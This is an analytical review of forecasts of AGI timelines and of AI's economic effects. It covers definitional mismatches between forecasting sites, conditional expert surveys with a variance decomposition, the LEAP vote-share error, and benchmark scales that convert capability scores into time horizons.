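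The weight given to each model could matter as much as the targets. One staff member gave 83% of the weight to a model by Ajeya Cotra based on the computing power of brains and evolution, and another gave it 42%. The combined chance of transformative or general AI by 2050 is about 40% with the first person's weights and 26% with the second's.

80,000 Hours avoids most of this by listing forecasts separately, with the strengths and weaknesses of each group, so readers can decide whom to believe. It compares the year by which each group gives AGI a 25% chance: 2026 for leaders of AI companies, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for Samotsvety, about 2032 for published AI researchers and 2047 for the tournament's superforecasters. These dates are no longer current. The Metaculus median was 2031 in the review, and has since risen to 2033 and then fallen to 2030.

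Another flaw of dashboards that pool several markets into one date is that the date can move later when AI passes a milestone. Suppose a dashboard averaged July's two Metaculus medians, September 2027 and November 2030, and displayed April 2029. If somebody then ran the Atari test, an AI passed, and Metaculus closed the easier question, only the later date would remain, and the display would jump from April 2029 to November 2030, 19 months later.

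Pooling forecasts can mislead even when their criteria match exactly. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and has shown an "expected" year of 2036. An expected year is a mean, and a small chance of very late dates pulls a mean well past the median. Part of the difference from Metaculus therefore comes from comparing a mean with a median.

Medians for different questions on one site can't be combined into a timeline either. In July, Metaculus users expected superintelligence a median of 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. This doesn't show that anyone expects superintelligence before general AI, because medians don't add and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with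 about 1,900 for general AI.

### One label, several definitions

A review can also go wrong by treating different targets as the same. The 80,000 Hours table gives Metaculus a four-part definition that includes robotics. The tournament replaced robotics with an Atari game, and Samotsvety forecast a single, tougher Turing test, but the table marks both as using the "same definition". This makes forecasts of three different events look like a disagreement of up to 20 years about one event.

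Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The philosophers Müller and Bostrom had used the term for AI that matches an ordinary person in most professions. The AI Impacts definition covers every task and is much harder to meet. Sarma and colleagues apply Müller and Bostrom's definition to the AI Impacts results in their methods chapter, although they define HLMI in their summary as outperforming humans at every task.

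Researchers put full automation 69 years after machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply than people. The summary instead describes the earlier milestone as AI that does *most* jobs as well as a typical person. It also says that full automation requires economic deployment, although the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Both errors make the 69-year gap seem more reasonable than it is.

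Sarma and colleagues used language models to draft most of the text, and they list "conflated distinct concepts" among the faults they had to correct. People make this kind of mistake too. 80,000 Hours describes HLMI as doing every task better *or* more cheaply than humans, while the survey's definition requires both. A machine that does mediocre work cheaply could meet the 80,000 Hours description but not the survey's definition.

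### Following the same forecasters

The group of people answering a forecasting question can change over time, even if the question stays the same. The general AI question had 314 forecasters in October 2022 and about 1,800 three years later, so new forecasters could have shifted the median without anyone changing their mind. An alternative is to follow named people who keep forecasting the same event. The respondent and the definition then stay fixed, so a change in the forecast reflects a change in that person's view.

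In April 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Because the same people forecast the same milestone both times, the shift of more than a year was a real change of opinion. The group's reasons for it included faster growth in METR's time horizons.

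In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) kept the milestone, added new methods for predicting it and arrived at slightly earlier dates. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) led with a different milestone, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the group's forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. A chart that joined April's 2028 to November's 2027 would connect forecasts of two different events, even though the same people made both.

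Comparisons over time also need to use the same statistic. Several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, compared the group's older most likely years with its newer medians, which exaggerated how much later its forecasts had become, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A person can think 2027 is the most likely single year for an event but give it only a 30% chance of happening by the end of that year. That person could later publish a median of 2030 without having changed their forecast.

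Few people publish regular updates, and those who do tend to be deeply involved in AI. The members of the AI Futures Project also share a model and much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. Their dates can't represent expert opinion. But the direction of their updates is easier to compare with other sources than the dates are, because a fixed definition affects the old and new forecasts alike. During 2026, their forecasts and the Metaculus median for general AI both moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues likewise trust the direction of recent shifts much more than any particular year.

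### Claims that AGI already exists

By some definitions, AGI already exists and there is nothing left to forecast. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had built AGI, he said that its contract with Microsoft no longer depended on the term, which he called a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term.

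Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, went further and said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, points out that neither man named a definition or a test. It therefore judged Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that saved its reasoning between steps. The test's makers warn that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI. AGI Society doesn't count the Navier–Stokes proof as Astra's achievement, because a different model found it.

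Others who say that AGI exists do define it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very capable (Musser, 2026, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). In 2023, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced that AGI had arrived, because language models could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

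Two pioneers of AGI research use different criteria. Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, which rules out models trained on most of the internet. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. The Metaculus question includes none of these criteria. Its median date for the first general AI was still in 2030 more than two months after Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

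## Forecasts of economic effects conditional on AI capabilities

Two people can agree on when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree about what it will do to the economy. A forecast of economic growth combines both beliefs. For example, a forecast of 2% annual growth in the 2040s could come from someone who expects AI to stay weak, or from someone who expects it to be very capable but thinks regulators, power shortages and slow-moving firms will limit its effects.

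A conditional survey separates the two beliefs. Researchers describe several levels of AI capability, ask how likely each one is, and then ask how fast the economy would grow at each level. If *s* stands for a level, a consistent forecaster's overall expectation is

expected growth = the sum, over every *s*, of P(*s*) × expected growth given *s*.

People who give different values of P(*s*) disagree about AI capabilities, but people can agree on those probabilities and still give different growth rates because they disagree about AI's effects. Of the stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish, the probabilities are about capability and the growth rates are about transformation.

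### A survey with three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the US economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They invited 4,866 experts between October 2025 and February 2026, and 147 (3%) finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. After checking qualifications, they kept 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

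Of the 69 economists, 43 work on growth and technology, 24 work on AI, and two came from a list of prominent economists that included Nobel laureates. They were younger and more often European than the invited economists as a whole, and 42% of them had fewer than 1,000 citations, compared with 25% of everyone invited. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to make up for this.

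The survey described three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs labs that make rapid advances in solar cells, with human assistants | Shortens years of research to months or days |
| Software | Handles half of freelance jobs that take a person about 8 hours | Handles almost all freelance jobs that take up to 5 days | Outperforms every freelance engineer |
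| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would accept, with normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Robots | Load dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do the dishes in any US home as fast as most people | Do the dishes, and fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

In the scenarios, AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a human professional. Respondents read that the scenarios described capability, not adoption, and that progress might be faster in some areas than in others. For each scenario, they then estimated the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would most often choose it as the best match for reality. AI has already advanced quickly in software. The work-week-long tasks that Faisal reported in November 2026 are well beyond the eight hours in the slow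 scenario, although METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs.

Respondents gave an overall growth forecast and a separate one for each of the three scenarios. The table gives the median forecasts of average annual growth over two five-year periods.

| | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
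| AI experts (industry and policy) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For 2025–2029, the median economist expected 2.0% growth in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. Weighting the three scenario forecasts by the economists' average probabilities gives 2.47%, close to their overall forecast of 2.5%. In the same calculation, doubling the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 28% would raise expected growth by only about 0.14 percentage points.

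Economists were much less certain about growth in a world with rapid progress, where their median 10th and 90th percentiles for 2045–2049 were 1% and 7%. The 90th percentile is less than half the 15% growth in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's question, although that question was about the whole world and a single year.

Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress but expected economic growth close to the recent average of 2.4%. A summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists their reasons. Electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants and data centers take years to build. Some economists expected an aging population, trade wars and lower immigration to cancel out part of the gain, and others pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.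 Respondents who forecast the highest growth tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

### Splitting the variance into four parts

Experts' growth forecasts can differ because the experts disagree about AI capabilities or because they disagree about the economic effects of those capabilities. To measure how much each kind of disagreement contributes, Karger and colleagues split up the variance of the forecasts, which is the square of the standard deviation.

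We can draw a growth rate from the experts' beliefs in three steps. We pick a forecaster, *I*, at random, then use that forecaster's probabilities to pick the scenario, *R*, which is either rapid or not. Finally, we draw a growth rate, *Y*, from the forecaster's distribution for that scenario. Forecasters who think rapid progress is likely appear more often in the rapid-scenario draws, so each forecaster's weight within a scenario is proportional to the probability they gave it.

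The law of total variance says that the variance of a whole population equals the average variance inside its groups plus the variance of the groups' averages. Applying it to scenarios and forecasters gives

V[*Y*] = E[V(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + V(E[*Y* | *R*]).

The first term is each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario. The second is disagreement between forecasters about average growth within a scenario. The third is the variance between scenarios, which arises because average growth is higher if progress is rapid.

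The variance between scenarios also has two sources. Let *m*₁ be the pooled average growth rate in the rapid scenario, *m*₀ the pooled average otherwise, and *p* the probability a forecaster gives to rapid progress. Then

V(E[*Y* | *R*]) = (*m*₁ − *m*₀)² × (the average of *p*(1 − *p*) + the variance of *p*).

The average of *p*(1 − *p*) reflects forecasters' individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and the variance of *p* reflects their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

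Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. Each forecaster's growth forecast has a standard deviation of 0.9 points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 points otherwise.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Average growth if rapid | Average growth otherwise | Average growth overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

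In the rapid scenario, the weights are in the ratio 40 to 10, so A counts for 80% and B for 20%, and the pooled average is 7.6%. Otherwise the ratio is 60 to 90, so A counts for 40% and B for 60%, and the pooled average is 2.24%. The difference between the two averages is 5.36 points, and the average chance of rapid progress is 25%. The variance between scenarios is therefore

5.36² × 0.25 × 0.75 = 5.39.

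Within scenarios, the forecasters' own uncertainty contributes 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47. Their disagreement contributes 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.19. The total variance is 6.05, and 89% of it is between scenarios.

Most of that 89% comes from A's and B's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, which accounts for 78% of the total variance. Their disagreement about the odds of rapid progress accounts for the other 11%. Their disagreement about growth within each scenario accounts for only 3% of the total variance, so they disagree mainly about AI progress.

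For the real experts, the result is the opposite. The last column combines the economists and the AI experts.

| Part of the variance | Invented forecasters | Real experts, growth in 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 79.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78.4% | 5.1% |
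| Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress | 10.7% | 0.4% |

The experts' own uncertainty makes up 84% of the variance, so they are far less sure of their forecasts than the differences between them suggest. The rest is disagreement between experts, nearly all of it about growth within a scenario. This disagreement within scenarios contributes a standard deviation of about 0.6 points to the experts' growth forecasts, while disagreement about the odds of rapid progress contributes about 0.1.

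### Do experts disagree mainly about effects?

Karger and colleagues conclude that forecasts differ mainly because forecasters disagree about the economic effects of a given level of AI capability, rather than about how fast AI will improve. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the reverse in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), after collecting published forecasts of AI's effect on growth. He thought differing views on how fast AI would improve mattered more than differing views on AI's current impact, the speed of adoption and how well AI can substitute for human services.

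Some published forecasts of AI's economic effects assume very different AI capabilities. Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and Anton Korinek, whose model of an economy after AGI allows productivity to grow by more than 18% a year. Acemoglu is writing about tools that can do a limited set of tasks profitably, and Korinek about machines that can replace most workers, so they could agree on the economics and still publish these numbers. Tawil, in *The AI Labor Debate*, lists the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption as one dispute, which makes sense if people who expect fast progress also tend to expect fast adoption.

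The formula for the variance between scenarios helps explain why Cunningham and the survey suggest opposite conclusions. Disagreement about the odds of rapid progress affects growth forecasts only in proportion to (*m*₁ − *m*₀)², and the surveyed experts think rapid progress would add only about one point to growth. Suppose the average probability and the growth rates stayed the same, but the experts disagreed about AI as much as possible, with some certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it wouldn't happen. Their disagreement would then account for all the variance between scenarios, which is only about 5% of the total and a third of the share from disagreement within scenarios.

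The two kinds of disagreement would matter equally if rapid progress added about six points to growth instead of one, with everything else unchanged. Six points is close to the 5.4 in the invented example. Cunningham and Karger and colleagues can therefore both be right, because Cunningham is describing a debate that includes people who expect explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues are describing a sample of experts who mostly don't.

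The timing of the questions also makes the effect of rapid progress look small. The growth question covers the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. If AI surpassed the best human workers in the summer of 2030, that would count as rapid progress, but it could raise growth in the forecast period only through investment made in advance.

The forecasts for 2045–2049 leave enough time for economic effects to appear, but the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Someone who expects slow progress until 2030 and superhuman AI by 2040 would forecast high growth in the "slow" scenario, while someone who expects AI to stall would not. The decomposition would count this difference as disagreement about AI's economic effects, even though the two people disagree only about AI progress. Among all experts, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 26%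 of the variance in growth in 2045–2049, up from 15.5% in the earlier period, and some of the increase may come from different expectations about AI in the 2030s and 2040s.

Another objection is that the decomposition has only two scenarios. Respondents gave 10th and 90th percentiles for growth overall and in the rapid scenario, but not in the slow and moderate scenarios. Karger and colleagues therefore combined those two into one and worked out its distribution from the other answers. But experts disagreed most about whether progress will be slow or moderate. The middle half of them put the chance of slow progress between 18% and 60%, compared with 5% to 20% for rapid progress. Combining the two scenarios counts this disagreement as disagreement about economic effects.

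By a rough calculation, this could mean that effects account for about three times as much of the variance as AI, instead of nearly forty times as much. If the probabilities of slow progress follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 31 points. The median expert forecast 0.9 points more growth in the moderate scenario than in the slow one, so this disagreement would produce a standard deviation of about 0.28 points in the growth forecasts, or about 3.5% of the total variance. Counting that 3.5% under AI instead of effects changes the split from 15.5% for effects and 0.4% for AI to roughly 12% and 4%.

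Even the 12% isn't all about AI. Suppose two economists agree that rapid AI progress would add one percentage point to growth, but one expects 2% growth without it and the other expects 3%, because they disagree about immigration. Their whole disagreement counts as disagreement within scenarios, though none of it concerns AI. About 70% of the disagreement that Karger and colleagues found within scenarios was in the combined slow and moderate scenario, where differences like this probably matter most. Comparing each forecaster's rapid and slow forecasts would remove much of the problem, because beliefs about immigration or trade mostly affect both.

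Karger and colleagues discuss how loosely the scenarios are worded. Each scenario combines research, software, writing and robots, so two people can choose "rapid" while imagining different capabilities. One may also imagine AI that barely meets the description, and the other AI that far exceeds it. Some of their disagreement about growth would then be disagreement about capabilities. Karger and colleagues think the problem is small because the people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. That addresses differences in the mix of abilities people imagined, but not in how far they imagined AI exceeding the description.

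The survey displayed past growth rates prominently next to the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stuck too closely to them. Such anchoring would pull the forecasts for every scenario toward the past average and make the difference between scenarios look smaller. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the distributions, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. Because some experts had forecast growth well above 10% in the rapid scenario, the cap shrinks the difference between scenarios further, although it also hides some disagreement about effects.

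Karger and colleagues also had to drop some answers because they were inconsistent. For example, someone might give rapid progress a 50% chance and report a standard deviation of 3 points for growth in that scenario, but only 2 points overall. The rapid scenario alone contributes at least 4.5 to the overall variance, which is supposed to be 4, so no forecast for the other scenarios could make the answers consistent. Such contradictions are more likely when a person thinks rapid progress is probable and its effects uncertain. For growth in 2025–2029, 7% of the economists' distributions and 22% of the AI experts' were dropped. (The paper's text gives a range of 11% to 21% for economists across all questions, but its table shows 6% to 16%.) The analysis may therefore have excluded some of the people who would have added most to the disagreement about AI.

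The result holds for labor force participation as well as growth. For participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios makes up 51.5% of the variance among all experts, and disagreement about the chance of rapid progress makes up 0.4%. The problem of AI progress after 2030 applies here too, but 2050 is late enough for the effects of rapid progress to appear. There is good evidence that these experts' odds of rapid progress by 2030 explain little of the spread in their economic forecasts, but much weaker evidence that the rest of the spread comes from different views about how AI affects an economy.

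### The same scenarios with a different panel

In February 2026, 231 experts, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey. The table compares the two surveys' medians. Both surveys used the same scenarios, so the comparison helps check how much forecasts can differ when the definitions are the same.

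| | Chance of rapid progress, main survey | Chance of rapid progress, LEAP | Growth in 2025–2029 if rapid, main survey | Growth in 2025–2029 if rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| All experts | 10% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Public | 19% | 20% | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The median LEAP expert thought rapid progress twice as likely as the median expert in the main survey did, so expert surveys can disagree even when they share a definition. This may be partly because economists made up 57% of the experts in the main survey but only 23% in LEAP, which also included computer scientists. That can't fully explain the difference, because LEAP's median was also twice as high among economists alone. But the LEAP economists may have differed from those in the main survey, since most were professors and their median citation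 count was about 2,200.

Timing is another possible explanation. LEAP collected its answers between February 9 and March 2, while people had been answering the main survey since October. Karger and colleagues suggest that expectations of AI progress may have risen in between. They can't distinguish this from the effect of the change of panel without comparing early and late answers within the main survey.

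The economists' median forecast of overall growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5% in both surveys, despite the doubled odds of rapid progress. This fits their view that rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, so raising its probability by ten percentage points would add 0.1 points to expected growth. The median for all experts was 2.5% in the main survey and 2.7% in LEAP.

In a later wave, LEAP's forecasters associated rapid progress with a doubling of GDP growth in advanced economies, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. That is more than the economists expected, but far less than the explosive growth some AI researchers predict.

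### A share of votes is not a probability

When LEAP first used the three scenarios, in June 2025, it asked a different question. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The first version of the report nevertheless said that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario.

A forecast share of votes can be very different from a probability. A poll analyst may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through what this means for the panel, and a simplified version of the example shows the problem. Suppose a panelist thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to vote for "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects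 20% to do so anyway. Her average expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

This is the best answer if the organizers score forecasts by squared error, as titotal says they do. If they scored by absolute error, the best answer would be the median share, 20%. If they asked for the probability that "rapid" would get the most votes, she should say 23%, assuming another scenario wins whenever progress isn't rapid. Her best answer therefore depends on the question and the scoring rule as well as on her beliefs.

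Nobody knows which question the panelists thought they were answering. The description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages and didn't repeat the question at the end, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. After discussions with titotal, the Institute corrected the report and its announcement post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The description is now accurate, but the probabilities that panelists would have given are still unknown.

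Ezra Karger, who worked on both surveys, defended asking people to predict the panel's verdict because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the organizers can count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts. He also argued that the error didn't affect the report's main findings. titotal accepts that it concerned one question out of 18, but points out that this was one of only a few questions about AI progress in general. titotal recommends asking people first for their own probabilities and then, separately, for their forecast of the panel's verdict. The organizers could then score the second answer and still learn from the first what people believe about AI.

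In their main survey, Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The answers are therefore probabilities, but they still include a guess about how other experts will judge the evidence. The questionnaire also showed respondents LEAP's averages from June 2025, which were expected shares of votes rather than probabilities: 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The economists' average for the moderate scenario was 47.4%, almost the same as LEAP's, but their average for the rapid scenario was eight percentage points below LEAP's, so they didn't simply copy the numbers.

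Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that the slow scenario already includes household robots and AI that does half of day-long freelance software jobs, with no lower option. At the time, the Metaculus median date for a reliable household robot was in mid-2032, later than the scenario's deadline, although that question had stricter criteria. A respondent who expects almost no progress has to choose "slow", as does one who expects everything in its description. The label may also lead people to think that a great deal of progress is the minimum to expect. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that the question asks only for the best match, so "slow" covers anything below it. The answers are therefore usable if readers don't take a 39% chance of "slow" to mean a 39% chance that AI will do everything in the slow scenario.

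### Conditioning on automated AI research

Shortly after GPT-5's release, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used the same approach in a smaller survey about a more extreme possibility, that AI could take over AI research and greatly speed up its own progress. They questioned 10 superforecasters and 8 people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI.

They chose "effective compute" as their measure of how fast AI improves. It combines the computing power used to train models with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better algorithms halve the amount needed for any given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The question was whether, at some point before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration.

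| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Assuming AI that beats researchers on month-long projects reduced the difference between the groups' medians from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do such projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. The two groups therefore seem to disagree on this question mainly about AI's abilities, as Cunningham would expect. The superforecasters' median forecast for acceleration was 8% overall and 18% given such AI, so a person who holds both views can give such AI at most a 44% chance. A person with the experts' median views can give it up to 98%.

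Nearly all the convergence came from the superforecasters. The experts' median hardly moved, so they either expected AI to be able to do such projects anyway or thought this ability would make little difference to the pace of progress. Learning that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have given both groups little new information, because many of them already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

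The forecasters also estimated the chances of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Because the superforecasters started so low, their estimates rose very little in percentage points, and the two groups stayed far apart. This looks like the disagreement about effects that Karger and colleagues found.

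However, the written explanations suggest that the groups were picturing different kinds of AI. Most experts assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI, while superforecasters were divided on whether it would. Some of their disagreement about disasters and energy is therefore still about how capable the AI would be. But superforecasters also doubted that AGI itself would change energy use so quickly, because of physical limits and human intervention. Better question wording would therefore probably not make the groups agree.

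METR calls the results suggestive. With so few people, one or two answers can heavily affect a median. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. Some participants' estimates of the same probability differed by several orders of magnitude.

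## Models that turn benchmark results into forecasts of broad milestones

Each survey respondent decides privately how progress on tests relates to AGI or economic growth. A model makes that step explicit. It extends the trend in something measurable, such as a time horizon, and assumes that a certain level corresponds to the broad milestone. This converts a forecast of the measurable quantity into a forecast of the milestone. Anyone who doubts the resulting date can look for the assumption behind it and change it, so disagreements about the date usually become disagreements about the assumption.

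### A common scale for benchmarks

Benchmarks are hard to compare even with each other. Tests that suited the models of 2023 are too easy to separate current ones, and the older models would score close to zero on the tests that replaced them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. Their equation is

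score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Results from models tested on two benchmarks make it possible to put both benchmarks on the same scale. In this invented example, the easy benchmark defines that scale, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

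| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | 12% |
| Model Y | 88% | 50% |
| Model Z | Not tested | 88% |

Since σ(1) is 73% and σ(2) is 88%, X has a capability of 1 and Y has a capability of 2. Y scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. X is one unit below that difficulty and scores 12%, which is σ(−2), so the hard benchmark's slope is 2. Z scores 88% on it, so 2 × (*C* − 2) = 2, and Z's capability is 3. Z would score about 95% on the easy benchmark, which it never took. If only Y had taken both benchmarks, the slope would be unknown, and Z's capability could be anything above 2.

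Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues look for the values that best fit all the scores together. Scores near 0% or 100% help little in estimating these values. On WinoGrande, the old common-sense test that they use to set their scale, going from 97% to 99% would require a gain of 1.1 units of capability, or about two years of progress at the recent pace, and a few faulty questions could hide that much improvement.

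The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5, at 2.09, to GPT-5, at 2.65. To give the units a meaning, Ho and colleagues fitted them to METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58).

The fit explains 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, while the typical single benchmark explains 62%. The formula gives a horizon of three hours for GPT-5, compared with the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured. At a gain of 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

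Extending the trend gives a capability of 4.4 in October 2028, which the formula converts to about 1,900 hours, nearly a working year. Ho and colleagues report it as 17 weeks, which is roughly right only when counting 168 hours per week. A reader who assumed 40-hour weeks would take this to mean a third of a year's work.

The scale leaves out speed and price, and its benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning. A single number per model also doesn't show where a model is specialized. Claude models did better than their scores on the scale implied on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The scores also depend on how the tests are chosen, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. A more basic limitation for forecasting broad milestones is that no point on the scale corresponds to AGI. Forecasters can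 use the scale to translate one narrow target into another, but they still have to decide which level is enough for a broad one.

### Anthropic's version of the scale

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic uses its own version of the index, which it calls an "internal fork" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. This version draws on hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones (*Epoch AI*, reference page). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shows trends in Anthropic's ECI scores alongside its pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning.

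Even so, the two scales agree closely on older models. The table compares capability scores from Ho and colleagues with the Anthropic scores listed in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report by 机器之心 on Kaplan's article. The last column converts one scale into the other using a straight line through the points for GPT-4o and o3.

| Model | Ho and colleagues | Anthropic's index | Straight line |
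|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 127 | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 130 | 128.2 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 1.97 | 132.9 | 132.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 137 | 136.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 140.5 | 140.4 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 142.5 | 142.2 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 149 | 149 |

One unit on the original scale equals about 30 points on Anthropic's. Combined with the time-horizon formula, this implies that the horizon doubles with every 5.6 points. Epoch AI found about 5 points per doubling when it launched the public index.

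The same conversions can turn recent scores into time horizons. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 176.4 converts to 54 hours, and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 179.4 converts to 78 hours. Both are within a factor of two of the work week that models had reached in METR's November update, which is a good result for a formula based on models with horizons of a few hours at most. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November, which converts to about 184 hours, more than a working month. That figure is much less certain because it assumes that both conversions hold far beyond the data they are based on.

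Pretraining loss would give a different picture of progress. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, although o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss of 0.876 but scores 12 points below o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that large-scale reinforcement learning adds a great deal of ability while hardly changing the loss.

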